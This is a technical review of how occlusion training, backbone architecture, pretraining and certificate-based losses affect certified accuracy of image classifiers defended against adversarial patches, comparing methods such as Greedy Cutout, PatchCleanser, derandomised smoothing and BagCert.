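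Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a fraction a of images carries a patch, and count an attacked image as correct only if it has a certificate. The expected accuracy is then 83.1 − 25.0a with Random Cutout and 82.0 − 19.7a with Greedy Cutout, so Greedy Cutout is more accurate only if a is above about 0.21. The calculation is crude because some attacked images without a certificate would still be classified correctly, and because an error that an attacker chose may do much more harm than an ordinary one. Someone defending a car against deliberate attacks could reasonably accept the lower clean accuracy even if attacks were rare.

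### Why the choice of masks matters

Unlike Random Cutout, Greedy Cutout uses the certifier's own masks, with their exact sizes and positions, and picks the hardest of them. To find out which of these two changes matters, Saha and colleagues also trained networks with masks chosen in other ways.

One control draws masks at random from the certifier's set, so the network trains on the same kind of image that certification uses, but without a search for difficult cases. Another control places the masks with Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that contribute most to the network's prediction. This takes little computation and gives a guess at where a mask would do the most damage.

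Greedy Cutout gave higher certified accuracy than either, so its advantage does not come only from matching the certifier's masks. Choosing masks by measured loss also works better than choosing them from a Grad-CAM map of important regions, probably because a network can sometimes do without a region it normally relies on. For example, it might rely mainly on a dog's face when the whole dog is visible, yet still recognise the dog by its body when the face is hidden. Grad-CAM would place the mask over the face, even if another mask raised the loss more.

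The last control is exhaustive search, which always finds the true worst pair. It generally performed about as well as greedy search, suggesting that a better search algorithm would help little. If missed pairs like the two bicycle wheels were an important cause of failed certificates, training on them should have produced a clear gain. The remaining failures probably have other causes, such as masks that hide the whole object or limits in the network. Changes to the architecture, the pretraining or the loss could still help with some of these.

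For the vision transformer, exhaustive search did worse than greedy search on both CIFAR datasets. It certified 89.5% of images on CIFAR-10, against 92.0% for greedy search, and 70.2% on CIFAR-100, against 74.5%. The exhaustive search results are barely above the 89.1% and 69.2% that Xiang and colleagues published for Random Cutout.

So harder masks are not always better for training. The hardest pair of masks may hide the whole object, and the network can then reduce its loss only by memorising the image or associating the class with its background. Greedy search may more often pick a pair that is difficult but leaves something to recognise. This explanation is a guess, and variation between training runs could account for part of the difference.

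Saha and colleagues did not run the 666-pair search on ImageNet, so the near-tie between greedy and exhaustive search comes from easier settings than their main results. Exhaustive search might still find pairs that greedy search misses on ImageNet.

### A large gain on traffic signs

The biggest recent claim for occlusion training comes from the traffic-sign study by Saxena and colleagues. Their mask-aware training applies two of the certifier's 36 masks to every training image. It draws the first at random from the whole grid. Half of the time, it draws the second from the 16 masks in the middle of the grid, and otherwise from the whole grid. The method doesn't measure the loss under different masks, so it takes no more compute than Random Cutout.

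The middle gets extra weight because errors were concentrated under the four central masks. Mask-aware training raised certified accuracy from 1.7% to 53.5% for the small convolutional network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for the ResNet-50. Clean accuracy inside the defence fell by 0.6 points for the small network and by 2.4 points for the ResNet.

The researchers also tested the networks on actual patches, optimised separately for each image. With normal training, PatchCleanser slightly reduced the ResNet's accuracy on patched images, from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network misread so many masked signs. With mask-aware training, PatchCleanser raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%. The patches targeted the undefended network, so an attacker who took the defence into account might do better. Still, the results illustrate that a sound certifier can be useless or even harmful when the network inside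 it is unsuitable.

The study's weakness is its baseline, which had no occlusion training. Saxena and colleagues call this baseline the "original PatchCleanser", although they acknowledge that PatchCleanser uses Cutout. They did not train a network with Random Cutout for comparison, so their gains of 52 and 55 points measure the difference between some occlusion training and none.

The traffic-sign experiments did not test Random Cutout, but PatchCleanser's SVHN results suggest that it might well have produced most of the improvement. SVHN's house numbers resemble traffic signs in that a small central symbol decides the class, and the patch size and number of masks were the same. A ResNet without occlusion training certified 0.9% of SVHN images, similar to the 4.8% on traffic signs. Random Cutout alone raised this to 65.3%, a larger gain than mask-aware training achieved on traffic signs.

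The study also can't show whether the weighting towards the centre helps, because both mask-aware networks used it. About 27% of training images have at least one of the four central masks with the weighting, only slightly more than the 21% or so expected if both masks were drawn at random from the whole grid. Saha and colleagues' controls included nearly the same recipe, random pairs from the certifier's set, and Greedy Cutout beat it on other datasets.

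It is also unclear which signs gained certificates. Saxena and colleagues attribute the original failure to speed-limit signs looking the same once a mask hides the digits. If the masks hid the digits completely, no training could fix this. The best network certified 1,200 images from a test set of 651 speed-limit signs and 1,349 others. That total is compatible with a large recovery on speed-limit signs or none at all, a difference that would matter a great deal for a car.

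A more informative experiment would train the same ResNet on the same signs with four recipes: Random Cutout, random pairs from the certifier's set, the same pairs with the central weighting, and Greedy Cutout. It would also report certified accuracy separately for speed-limit signs. Until someone does this, the traffic-sign study is good evidence that double masking needs occlusion training, but not that the certifier's own masks are the best to train with.

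### Later comparisons of random and greedy masks

*PatchDEMUX* repeats the comparison for classifiers that name several objects in one image. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies double masking to each. The tests used MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, and a patch covering about 2% of the image.

The results are in average precision, which summarises precision over a range of recall levels. Precision is the share of the objects reported by the classifier that are actually present, and recall is the share of the objects present that it reports. Certified average precision uses worst-case counts of correct and incorrect answers, so no patch can push the true figure below it.

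The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer for five epochs with Random Cutout, with Greedy Cutout on the 3 × 3 grid, or with Greedy Cutout on the 6 × 6 grid. All three raised certified average precision by six to seven points over the untuned network. Greedy Cutout scored almost one point higher than Random Cutout. The single-label experiments produced the same ranking, and there too fine-tuning with Random Cutout brought a larger gain than switching from Random to Greedy Cutout.

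Unlike on ImageNet, greedy masks did not reduce performance on clean images. Average precision inside the defence was 83.8% without fine-tuning, 85.0% with Random Cutout and 85.3% with Greedy Cutout on either grid. Training for more than five epochs led to overfitting, which suggests that running Random Cutout for longer, to match the computation used by Greedy Cutout, would not have closed the gap, at least on this task.

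The small advantage of greedy masks may have to do with the task. An image of a dog beside a bicycle needs a separate certificate for each object, and different masks hide the dog and the bicycle. Greedy Cutout chooses one pair of masks per image, based on the combined loss over all classes, so it cannot train on the worst case for each object at once. The multi-size version might have behaved differently, but it was left out because of difficulties splitting the large masks into small ones. Rounding can cause such difficulties. For example, with a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, one of the small masks extends a pixel beyond the large one.

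*PatchDEMUX* also tested each network with two proof procedures. The tighter one uses the fact that a single patch cannot be in two places at once, so an attacker who targets the dog in an image may be unable to target the bicycle too. It added about three points of certified average precision to every network, whether or not the network had been fine-tuned. The gains from training and proof are therefore additive here, and the gain from occlusion training is about twice as large.

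No independent repeat of the ImageNet comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026, and Greedy Cutout has not become the standard recipe. Lyu and colleagues cite Saha and colleagues, but fine-tuned their own networks with PatchCleanser's Random Cutout. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a new certifier, but it does not test whether the new certifier keeps its lead when both defences use networks trained on harder masks.

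## Experiments that change the architecture or the pretraining

A comparison between a ResNet and a vision transformer usually changes part of the training recipe along with the architecture, even when the certifier stays the same. Researchers rarely train an ImageNet backbone from scratch. Instead, they download public weights that were pretrained with a recipe somebody else chose.

In most of these comparisons, the transformer certifies more images, often by at least ten percentage points. Experiments that keep the architecture fixed show that training alone can produce differences just as large.

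### Six backbones under derandomised smoothing

Salman and colleagues tested three sizes of vision transformer (ViT-T, ViT-S and ViT-B, for tiny, small and base) and three ResNets under the same smoothing procedure. They fine-tuned each network on 19-pixel strips of ImageNet images and then certified it with strips of the same width. The table pairs the networks by size and gives accuracy in per cent, with certified accuracy for a 2% patch.

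| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy without the defence | Clean accuracy with smoothing | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 69.8 | 50.6 | 19.8 |
| ViT-T | 5 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 18.3 |
| ViT-S | 22 | 79.7 | 63.5 | 31.6 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 81.7 | 69.3 | 38.3 |

The transformer certifies more images in every pair despite being the smaller network, so its advantage can't come from having more parameters. Better classification doesn't fully explain the advantage either, since ViT-S is 3.6 points more accurate than ResNet-50 without the defence but certifies 13.3 points more images. For the smallest pair, however, the certified lead of 3.1 points is not much larger than the 2.3-point lead without the defence.

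ResNet-50 certifies fewer images than ResNet-18, although it has twice as many parameters and is 6.4 points more accurate without the defence. A larger network of the same type shouldn't normally be worse at recognising strips, so something in the fine-tuning probably didn't suit ResNet-50.

On CIFAR-10, with a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, the transformers' leads were smaller and more even, between 4.3 and 5.6 points.

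### Why transformers might handle hidden pixels better

Salman and colleagues propose an explanation based on how each architecture moves information across an image. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels or features. A ResNet therefore needs many layers to relate the top of a strip to the bottom, and each layer also processes the blank area on either side.

A standard vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each block into a token, a list of numbers that describes the block's content and position. In each attention layer, every token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. Tokens from the visible strip can therefore exchange information directly, starting in the first layer, and the network can learn to give the blank tokens little weight.

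The design also lets the network skip the blank tokens. A 19-pixel strip touches only two or three of the 14 columns of tokens, so the network processes 28 or 42 tokens instead of 196. This makes smoothing much faster. On a batch of 1,024 images, ViT-S took 14 seconds and ResNet-50 took 150.

Dropping the blank tokens barely changed the transformers' accuracy on strips, so it explains their speed but not their higher certified accuracy. If attention is the reason for that accuracy, it works by giving little weight to blank tokens that are still present.

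The main evidence for the proposed mechanism is accuracy on individual strips, where ViT-S beat ResNet-50 by up to 12 points. That gap is close to ViT-S's lead in certified accuracy, which confirms that the transformer gets more certificates because it classifies partly hidden images better. It doesn't show that attention is the cause, because better pretraining could have the same effect.

### Early stopping and strip width

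The same experiments also showed how much the ResNet results depended on training. Levine and Feizi had published a certified accuracy of 14.0% for smoothing on ImageNet with a 2% patch. Salman and colleagues found that ResNets severely overfit to the training strips, so test accuracy fell substantially if training went on too long. They therefore used early stopping, which keeps the weights from an earlier point in training. Their ResNet-50 certified 18.3% of images with the same proof.

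The researchers credit early stopping with the improvement, and they report in an appendix that choosing an earlier checkpoint brought a gain of nearly 10%. The new run also started from pretrained weights, so the difference between 14.0% and 18.3% does not isolate the effect of early stopping. The researchers changed only how they trained and selected the network, but a reader who saw only the scores might have attributed the second to a better certifier.

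The width of the training strips made an even larger difference. When Salman and colleagues widened the strips from 19 to 37 pixels for both training and certification, ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%. Wider strips also change the certifier, because they alter the vote condition, but using them at certification added less than a point. A ResNet-50 trained on 19-pixel strips and certified with 37-pixel ones reached only 19.0%, so about eight points came from training on the wider strips.

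ViT-S gained only 1.3 points from the best choice of training width. With each network trained at its best width, the transformer's lead over ResNet-50 fell from 13 points to about six. More than half of the apparent effect of architecture was therefore due to a training width that suited ViT-S better than ResNet-50.

This weakness is hard to avoid in experiments that vary one factor at a time. Salman and colleagues used the 19-pixel width from earlier work for every network. A shared setting can favour some networks over others, and only a search over settings for each network would reveal this. Such a search was impractical on ImageNet until smoothing became faster.

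### The same networks with a different recipe

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, ran a similar comparison with a different fine-tuning recipe. They trained for 120 epochs instead of 30, with another optimiser and a much lower learning rate. With the same patch and strip width, the results changed as follows:

- ResNet-50 certified 23.5% of images, 5.2 points more than in the experiments by Salman and colleagues.
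- ViT-S certified 27.8%, or 3.8 points fewer.
- ViT-B certified 28.7%, or 9.6 points fewer.

ViT-S therefore led ResNet-50 by 4.3 points instead of 13.3. Among the large networks, the convolutional ResNeXt-101 certified 35.0% and beat ViT-B, which is about the same size, at all three strip widths and all three patch sizes on ImageNet.

The inference rules also differed slightly. Chen and colleagues let a strip vote for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, whereas Salman and colleagues count one vote per strip. That could account for part of the change, but it is unlikely to explain why the ResNet improved while both transformers got worse. The training recipe is a more likely cause. ViT-B has four times as many parameters as ViT-S and beat it by 6.7 points in the experiments by Salman and colleagues, but by less than a point in those by Chen and colleagues, who probably trained the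 larger model badly. The starting weights may have differed too, since Chen and colleagues cite the original vision transformer, and Salman and colleagues used a later version with better training.

Across these experiments, certified accuracy for smoothing with a ResNet-50 has ranged from 14.0% to 27%. That 13-point range is as wide as the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-S that first made transformers look much better.

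The reversal doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues found that ViT-B certified 70.8% of images against a 4 × 4 patch, while ResNeXt-101 certified 60.7%. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions* (2025) cites Chen and colleagues among the work showing that transformers can certify better than convolutional networks. On ImageNet, that is true of Chen and colleagues' modified transformer but not of the ordinary ViT-B they tested.

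### Three backbones under double masking

Double masking hides far less of the image, so the same backbones needn't work best with it. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a 50-layer ResNet, ViT-B and the fully connected ResMLP. Without the defence, the three networks' accuracies on ImageNet were 82.3%, 84.8% and 80.2%. With networks trained using Random Cutout, PatchCleanser certified 53.0%, 62.1% and 53.8% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image.

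ResMLP certifies slightly more images than the ResNet (by 0.8 points), although it is a less accurate classifier, and the two networks tie against a 1% patch. Without occlusion training, ResMLP was 11.5 points ahead. Accuracy on whole images is therefore a poor guide to which backbone will do better inside a defence.

Whether ResMLP or the ResNet does better depends on both the dataset and the recipe. With Random Cutout, the ResNet certified more images on four of the other five datasets, by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 on SVHN. The evidence therefore does not establish that ResMLP is inherently better at handling masks.

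ResMLP also helps test the explanation based on attention. Like a transformer, it divides the image into blocks and mixes information from all of them in every layer. But its mixing weights are fixed after training, so it can't shift them away from blocks that a mask covers. If global mixing were enough, ResMLP should have certified almost as many images as ViT-B. It certified 8.3 percentage points fewer, which fits the idea that adapting the weights to each image matters. The test is weak because ResMLP was also 4.6 points less accurate than ViT-B without the defence.

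ViT-B did best on all six datasets, with or without occlusion training. Xiang and colleagues, citing earlier work, suggest that this is because vision transformers are more robust to hidden pixels. But they compared networks of different sizes. ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters as a 50-layer ResNet, and under smoothing, Salman and colleagues gained 6.7 points just by moving from ViT-S to ViT-B.

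The occlusion-training experiments showed that the transformer's lead also shrinks when both networks get better training, and the remaining lead may be largely due to size.

### Different pretraining for the same transformer

Pretraining can be tested more cleanly than architecture, because two sets of weights can have exactly the same structure. Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP*, a defence from 2022, compared three sets of public weights for a transformer of the size of ViT-B:

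- The original ViT learned to classify labelled images.
- DeiT also learned from labels, but with a recipe designed to work with ImageNet's own training images instead of a larger collection. It relies on heavy augmentation, including blanking out random rectangles.
- The masked autoencoder first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Its main network processes only the visible tokens, and a second, smaller network predicts the missing content. Labels come in only later, when the main network learns to classify.

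The most informative comparison is of certified detection. The certifier removes a square group of tokens at each position in turn and requires all the predictions to agree. Against a patch up to 33 pixels wide, it removes 3 × 3 tokens, which gives 144 masked versions of each image. Li and colleagues did no fine-tuning for this task, so differences in certified accuracy come from the original training. The table gives the results in per cent.

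| Weights | Clean accuracy | 3 × 3 tokens removed | 8 × 8 tokens removed | Two patches, each affecting 3 × 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 81.8 | 67.2 | 37.1 | 12.5 |
| DeiT | 81.9 | 71.4 | 48.4 | 26.4 |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.7 | 74.6 | 53.4 | 33.3 |

The original ViT and DeiT have the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy, but the share of images DeiT certifies is 4.2 percentage points higher in the easier test and 11.3 points higher when a third of the image is missing. Li and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, which is plausible because DeiT had already been trained on images with missing rectangles, but the two recipes also differ in other ways. The comparison also suggests that a larger pretraining collection does not make up for an unsuitable recipe, because the original ViT generally needed more images than ImageNet contains to reach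 this clean accuracy.

For certified recovery, the gain from masked pretraining was smaller. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the masked autoencoder on strips with the settings Salman and colleagues had used for DeiT. Against a 2% patch, certified accuracy rose from 38.3% to 40.3% with 19-pixel strips, and by similar amounts with wider strips. Fine-tuning probably narrows the gap because it trains both networks on images with hidden pixels. Doubling the fine-tuning time added another 1.1 points.

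A larger network helped more than either change. When the researchers used only every fifth strip to save time, the large version of the masked autoencoder certified 45.4% of images and the base version 39.6%.

### Learning to reconstruct from strips

Chen and colleagues brought the reconstruction task closer to the certifier. Their defence, ECViT, trains a transformer to fill in hidden parts of an image from a strip like those used in smoothing. Reconstructing a whole image from a 19-pixel strip would be close to impossible, so they made the task harder in three stages:

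1. The network receives about 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it.
2. It receives a strip covering 30% and reconstructs the surrounding 60%.
3. It receives a strip of the width used in certification and reconstructs the surrounding 30%.

Throughout, the loss combines reconstruction with ordinary classification:

loss = cross-entropy on the label + λ × reconstruction error

with λ = 1,000 to balance the two terms. The network doesn't predict raw pixels. Its targets are compressed descriptions of image blocks from another trained model, either a text-to-image system's encoder or an ordinary vision transformer.

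ECViT also restricts attention to tokens inside the visible strip, so it can process several strips in one pass. A comparison with an ordinary transformer therefore varies both the architecture and the training task. In the published results, ViT-B went from 28.7% to 40.7% on ImageNet with 19-pixel strips and a 2% patch.

Most of this gain disappears when the baseline is the ViT-B trained by Salman and colleagues. The table compares the certified accuracy (%) of ECViT with that of the ordinary transformers from both groups, for a 2% patch on ImageNet and a 4 × 4 patch on CIFAR-10.

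| Test | Ordinary transformer, Chen and colleagues | Ordinary transformer, Salman and colleagues | ECViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, small | 27.8 | 31.6 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet, base | 28.7 | 38.3 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 51.8 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 70.8 | 67.6 | 76.4 |

Compared with the better of the two baselines, ECViT scores 2.4 points higher with the base network on ImageNet and 2.7 points lower with the small network. Its only sizeable advantage is 5.6 points, with the base network on CIFAR-10. ECViT's gains over its own baselines are largest where those baselines are weakest, which suggests that it partly makes up for poor fine-tuning.

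A better-controlled experiment varied the number of reconstruction stages while keeping the total number of epochs constant. Three stages beat one in all six settings, by 1.2 to 2.9 points. All these networks had the restricted attention, so the gain comes from the training task. This gain is close to the two points that Li and colleagues found for the masked autoencoder, and both are far below the 12 points in ECViT's headline comparison.

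The stages account for only a small part of those 12 points. Even with one stage, ECViT-B certified 38.0%, which is 9.3 points more than the ordinary ViT-B. Chen and colleagues did not test the restricted attention without any reconstruction, so their experiments don't show how much of this gain came from each change. The restricted attention probably contributed little, because Salman and colleagues restricted attention in much the same way when they dropped the blank tokens, and accuracy on strips barely changed.

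### How much is due to the architecture

The main objection to crediting the architecture for the transformers' lead is that the transformers had better pretraining. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned all their networks the same way, apart from early stopping for the ResNets, but the ResNets started from TorchVision's standard weights and the transformers from DeiT's. The detection results in *ViP* show that pretraining could matter a great deal. If DeiT's recipe can add 4 to 11 points to a transformer without changing its clean accuracy, it might also help a ResNet.

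The objection applies to the other backbone comparisons too. Xiang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used public weights, which usually come from different recipes for different architectures. Using the same fine-tuning schedule for all networks doesn't remove the problem and may add to it, as the poor results for ViT-B under Chen and colleagues' schedule suggest.

Some of the advantage probably comes from the architecture. ViT-S has fewer parameters than ResNet-50 but beat it under both groups' recipes, and it still led by about six points when each network used the strip width that worked best for it. Four to six points is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lead for networks of this size on ImageNet with smoothing, but that includes any benefit from DeiT's pretraining. For large networks, the evidence is contradictory.

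The gain in speed is easier to attribute to the architecture, because a transformer can skip blank tokens however it was trained, while an ordinary convolutional network has to process the blank pixels. Skipping tokens also makes masked autoencoders efficient to train. The architecture therefore affects which pretraining recipes are practical, and part of the credit for masked pretraining arguably belongs to the transformer.

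To separate the effects of architecture and pretraining recipe, researchers would need to train both architectures with both recipes. They could pretrain a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S on ImageNet, once with the simple augmentation used for the older ResNet weights and once with DeiT's, and then tune the learning rate, stopping point and strip width separately for each of the four networks. If the ResNet caught up under DeiT's recipe, the ViT's lead would be mostly due to training. The architecture would explain whatever gap remained if both networks improved by the same amount.

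## Losses built from the certificate

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from ordinary cross-entropy on partly hidden images. Developers can also compute the loss from the certificate, so that training is aimed at making more images meet the proof's condition. This raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from almost nothing to about a quarter of the images or more when the certificate uses interval bounds. Nobody seems to have compared such a loss with ordinary cross-entropy for voting certifiers while keeping everything else fixed.

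### Worst-case scores from interval bounds

Chiang and colleagues begin with a single patch position. Each pixel inside the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its own value. If the intervals entering a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, a linear layer with weights W and bias b turns them into intervals with

midpoint = Wc + b and half-width = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The activation functions never decrease, so they can simply act on both ends of each interval. The last layer then gives a lowest and a highest possible score for every class. At patch position l, the correct class y beats a rival class k by at least

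mₖ(l) = lowest score of y − highest score of k

Let mₖ be the smallest of these margins over all positions. The image gets a certificate if mₖ is positive for every rival. Training applies cross-entropy to these worst-case margins instead of the actual scores:

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mₖ)), summed over all rivals k

As an example, take an image of a cat with only two pixels, a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, and a network that computes

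cat = 3a + 2b and dog = a + 1

The clean scores are 4.3 for cat and 1.9 for dog. The patch can cover either pixel:

- If it covers a, the cat score can fall to 1.6 and the dog score can rise to 2, so the margin bound is −0.4.
- If it covers b, the cat score can fall to 2.7 and the dog score stays at 1.9, so the margin bound is 0.8.

The smaller bound is negative, so the image gets no certificate. Ordinary cross-entropy is only 0.09, so training on it would hardly change the network. The certificate loss is ln(1 + e^0.4), or 0.91. To reduce it, training lowers the dog score's weight on a and raises the cat score's weight on b, which makes the result depend less on the first pixel.

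In fact, no patch can change this label. The calculation combined a = 0 for the cat score with a = 1 for the dog score, although a pixel can't have both values at once. The true difference between the scores is 2a + 2b − 1, which is at least 0.6 when the patch covers a. Chiang and colleagues avoid this error in the last layer by bounding the difference directly, but similar errors still build up in earlier layers.

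The certificate loss can raise certified accuracy by making the network harder to fool or by changing the weights so that the bounds become tighter. Certified accuracy alone doesn't measure how much each effect contributed.

### The gain over ordinary training

Chiang and colleagues report no certified accuracy for normally trained networks, but it cannot exceed those networks' accuracy under attack. On a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 images, a 5 × 5 patch reduced the accuracy of undefended networks from 66.5% to 0.4%. A small convolutional network trained with the certificate loss reached a certified accuracy of 24.9%. Neither kind of network uses masks or votes, so nearly all of the gain must come from training.

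For a 2 × 2 patch, ordinary training could reach at most 25.4%, while the certificate loss achieved 41.6%. The certificate loss also reduced clean accuracy, by about 18 points with the smaller patch and by half, to 33.9%, with the larger one.

This is good evidence against ordinary training, but not against other kinds of robust training. Chiang and colleagues left out adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples, partly because attacking every patch position would have taken even more computation than the bounds.

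### All patches, random patches and guided patches

All-patch training computes bounds for all 784 positions of a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image. Chiang and colleagues tried two versions that need less computation. Random-patch training uses a few random positions at each step. Guided-patch training uses a second network, a U-Net, to predict the margin at every position and help select those likely to be vulnerable. Certification still checks every position, so these shortcuts can't produce a false certificate.

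The table gives results for a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10. The small-network figures are averages over three architectures, and the large network has five convolutional layers and about 17 million parameters.

| Training | Positions per step | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-patch | 784 | small | 33.5 | 22.0 | 45.8 |
| Random-patch | 1 | small | 43.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
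| Random-patch | 10 | small | 38.8 | 18.6 | 0.8 |
| Guided-patch | 10 | small | 37.9 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Random-patch | 20 | large | 47.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
| Guided-patch | 20 | large | 47.6 | 29.6 | 23.8 |

With the architecture fixed, all-patch training certifies the most images. Only the number of patch positions in the loss changes, so the comparison isolates the effect of matching the loss more closely to the certificate. Going from one random position to ten brings most of the benefit. Using all 784 adds about three percentage points of certified accuracy but takes more than 50 times as much compute.

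With a fixed amount of computation, the less demanding versions give better results because they make it possible to train a larger network. Trained this way, the large network took a third of the time that all-patch training needed for the small ones, and its certified accuracy was eight points higher. Chiang and colleagues estimated that all-patch training of the large network would take about 15 days and did not attempt it, so it is unknown how much certified accuracy is lost by sampling positions for a network of that size.

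The case for guided training is weaker. Chiang and colleagues conclude that it consistently beats random training by a slim margin, and the averages for small networks support this. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the lead was 3.5 points for a 5 × 5 patch. But on CIFAR-10, random training did better with the two-layer convolutional network at both patch sizes, and with the large network against the 5 × 5 patch. The U-Net also slows training, so random training with more positions may use the time better.

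The results also show that certified accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls as the loss covers more positions. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, study this trade-off for small changes to every pixel, the problem interval-bound training was first developed for. They tuned each method automatically for many different balances between clean and certified accuracy. Several methods did better than their published results, and recent progress looked smaller than the original papers had suggested. Patch researchers have compared certificate losses at far fewer settings, so differences of one or two percentage points deserve little weight.

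### BagCert's margin loss

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) builds a loss from a vote count. Its defence, BagCert, uses a convolutional network in which each output depends on a small square of the image, between 5 and 13 pixels wide on CIFAR-10. The network gives each class a score of 0 or 1 at every place on a grid, so one place can vote for several classes or none. BagCert adds up the votes and returns the class with the most.

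Turning scores into 0 or 1 with a step function limits a patch's influence, as clipping does, but the function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope can't guide training. Metzen and Yatsura therefore use the step function to compute the votes and the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to update the weights.

The loss comes from the same vote condition as derandomised smoothing. If a patch can reach r votes, the correct class must lead its nearest rival by more than 2r. Metzen and Yatsura didn't want to train for only one patch size, so they average over all values of r from 0 up to a maximum R. For a lead d between 0 and 2R, the share of these values at which the image has no certificate is

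1 − d / 2R

Minimising this is the same as maximising the lead until it reaches 2R. With N places on the grid, the loss used in training is

loss = −min(d / N, M), where M = 2R / N

On CIFAR-10, the grid has 32 × 32 = 1,024 places. In the best network, each vote depends on a 7 × 7 pixel square and M = 0.5, so training pushes the lead towards 512 votes. The standard 5 × 5 patch can affect 11 × 11 = 121 places, and a certificate against it needs a lead of more than 242. The loss therefore keeps pushing the lead up well after the image is safe from that patch. A lead of more than 512 would be enough against a 10 × 10 patch, and Metzen and Yatsura found that the same network still certified a useful share of images at that size.

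An image that reaches the cap no longer affects training. Below the cap, every image has the same weight, whether it is one vote short of a certificate or hundreds. The loss follows the certificate much more closely than cross-entropy does, but it doesn't concentrate on the uncertified images that would be easiest to certify.

BagCert reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 5 × 5 patch. Metzen and Yatsura did not train the same network with ordinary cross-entropy, so their results don't show how much the margin loss contributed. They did vary M, and smaller values generally gave higher clean accuracy. They also replaced the step function with two smoother alternatives, in five runs each:

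- With the step function, all five runs converged to high accuracy.
- With a softmax, which makes the class scores at each place add up to one, all five converged to a lower accuracy.
- With a sigmoid, which gives each class a separate score between 0 and 1, one run came close to the step function and four collapsed to chance.

These runs show that the form of the votes matters, but all of them used the margin loss.

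When Metzen and Yatsura certified BagCert with the vote condition used in derandomised smoothing, its balance of clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same as that of Levine and Feizi's smoothing with square blocks, which was trained without a certificate loss. Metzen and Yatsura call this "somewhat surprising" and suggest that both defences were close to the best possible result under that condition. Alternatively, the margin loss may have improved BagCert's results while its architecture worsened them by a similar amount. BagCert's lead of about three points came from the certifier, because it appeared only when a tighter proof replaced the standard condition. The tighter proof counts the actual votes within reach of each patch position.

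On ImageNet, BagCert, trained with the margin loss, certified 18.9% of images against a 2% patch with the standard condition and 22.9% with the tighter one, compared with about 14% for Levine and Feizi. Salman and colleagues later reached 18.3% with a ResNet-50 and 38.3% with a vision transformer, using vertical strips and no certificate loss. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BagCert, which also protects against short, wide patches that touch nearly every vertical strip. Still, it gives no sign that the lack of a certificate loss was what limited smoothing's certified accuracy.

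### Training on single strips for a certificate about votes

Derandomised smoothing trains its network to classify one strip or block at a time. Levine and Feizi use the same random position for a whole batch of images, and Salman and colleagues choose a random strip for each image. The certificate, however, depends on the top class's lead once all of an image's votes are counted. *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping* (Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2021) takes a majority vote over random crops, so training on single crops with an ordinary loss would create the same mismatch between the loss and the certificate.

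If a certificate requires a lead of more than 100 votes out of 224, an image with a lead of 150 is already certified, and correcting more of its strips gains nothing. For an image with a lead of 90, correcting six strips that had voted for its nearest rival raises the lead to 102 and secures a certificate. Cross-entropy on single strips doesn't take this difference into account, whereas a margin loss capped just above 100 would produce gradients only for the second image.

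Cross-entropy also trains the network to predict the correct class on strips that contain no useful information. On an entirely black strip, the network can do no better than spread its probability over the classes. If every strip must vote for its top class, a tiny difference between these probabilities decides the vote, which is probably wrong.

Levine and Feizi came closest to measuring this effect. They compared a rule under which each strip votes for its top class with one under which it votes only for classes that score above a threshold, so it can abstain. The threshold rule raised certified accuracy against a 5 × 5 patch on their validation images from 22.2% to 53.2% on MNIST, but only from 57.4% to 58.1% on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because strips of MNIST digits are often completely black, while strips of photographs always contain something.

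This experiment changes the voting rule but not the loss. It shows that networks trained on single strips had learned which strips were uninformative, and that the top-class vote discarded this information. On CIFAR-10, uninformative strips evidently did little harm. The experiment can't show whether a loss on the total lead would move more images over the threshold, and nobody seems to have published a direct test.

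Training on the full vote would take a lot of compute, because each ImageNet image needs 224 runs of the network and gradients through all of them. BagCert avoids this by computing every vote in one pass. The transformer in *PATCHCURE* that restricts attention to 14 separate columns could do something similar. A developer could add a vote for each column, then train one copy of the network with cross-entropy on each column and another with BagCert's margin loss. Comparing their certified accuracy under the same certifier would measure the effect of the mismatch between training loss and certificate on a modern backbone.

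### Worst-case masking as a certificate loss

Double masking needs no new kind of loss, because its certificate is already a statement about ordinary predictions. An image without a certificate has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 on its worst pair of masks, so

share of images without a certificate ≤ average worst-pair loss / ln 2

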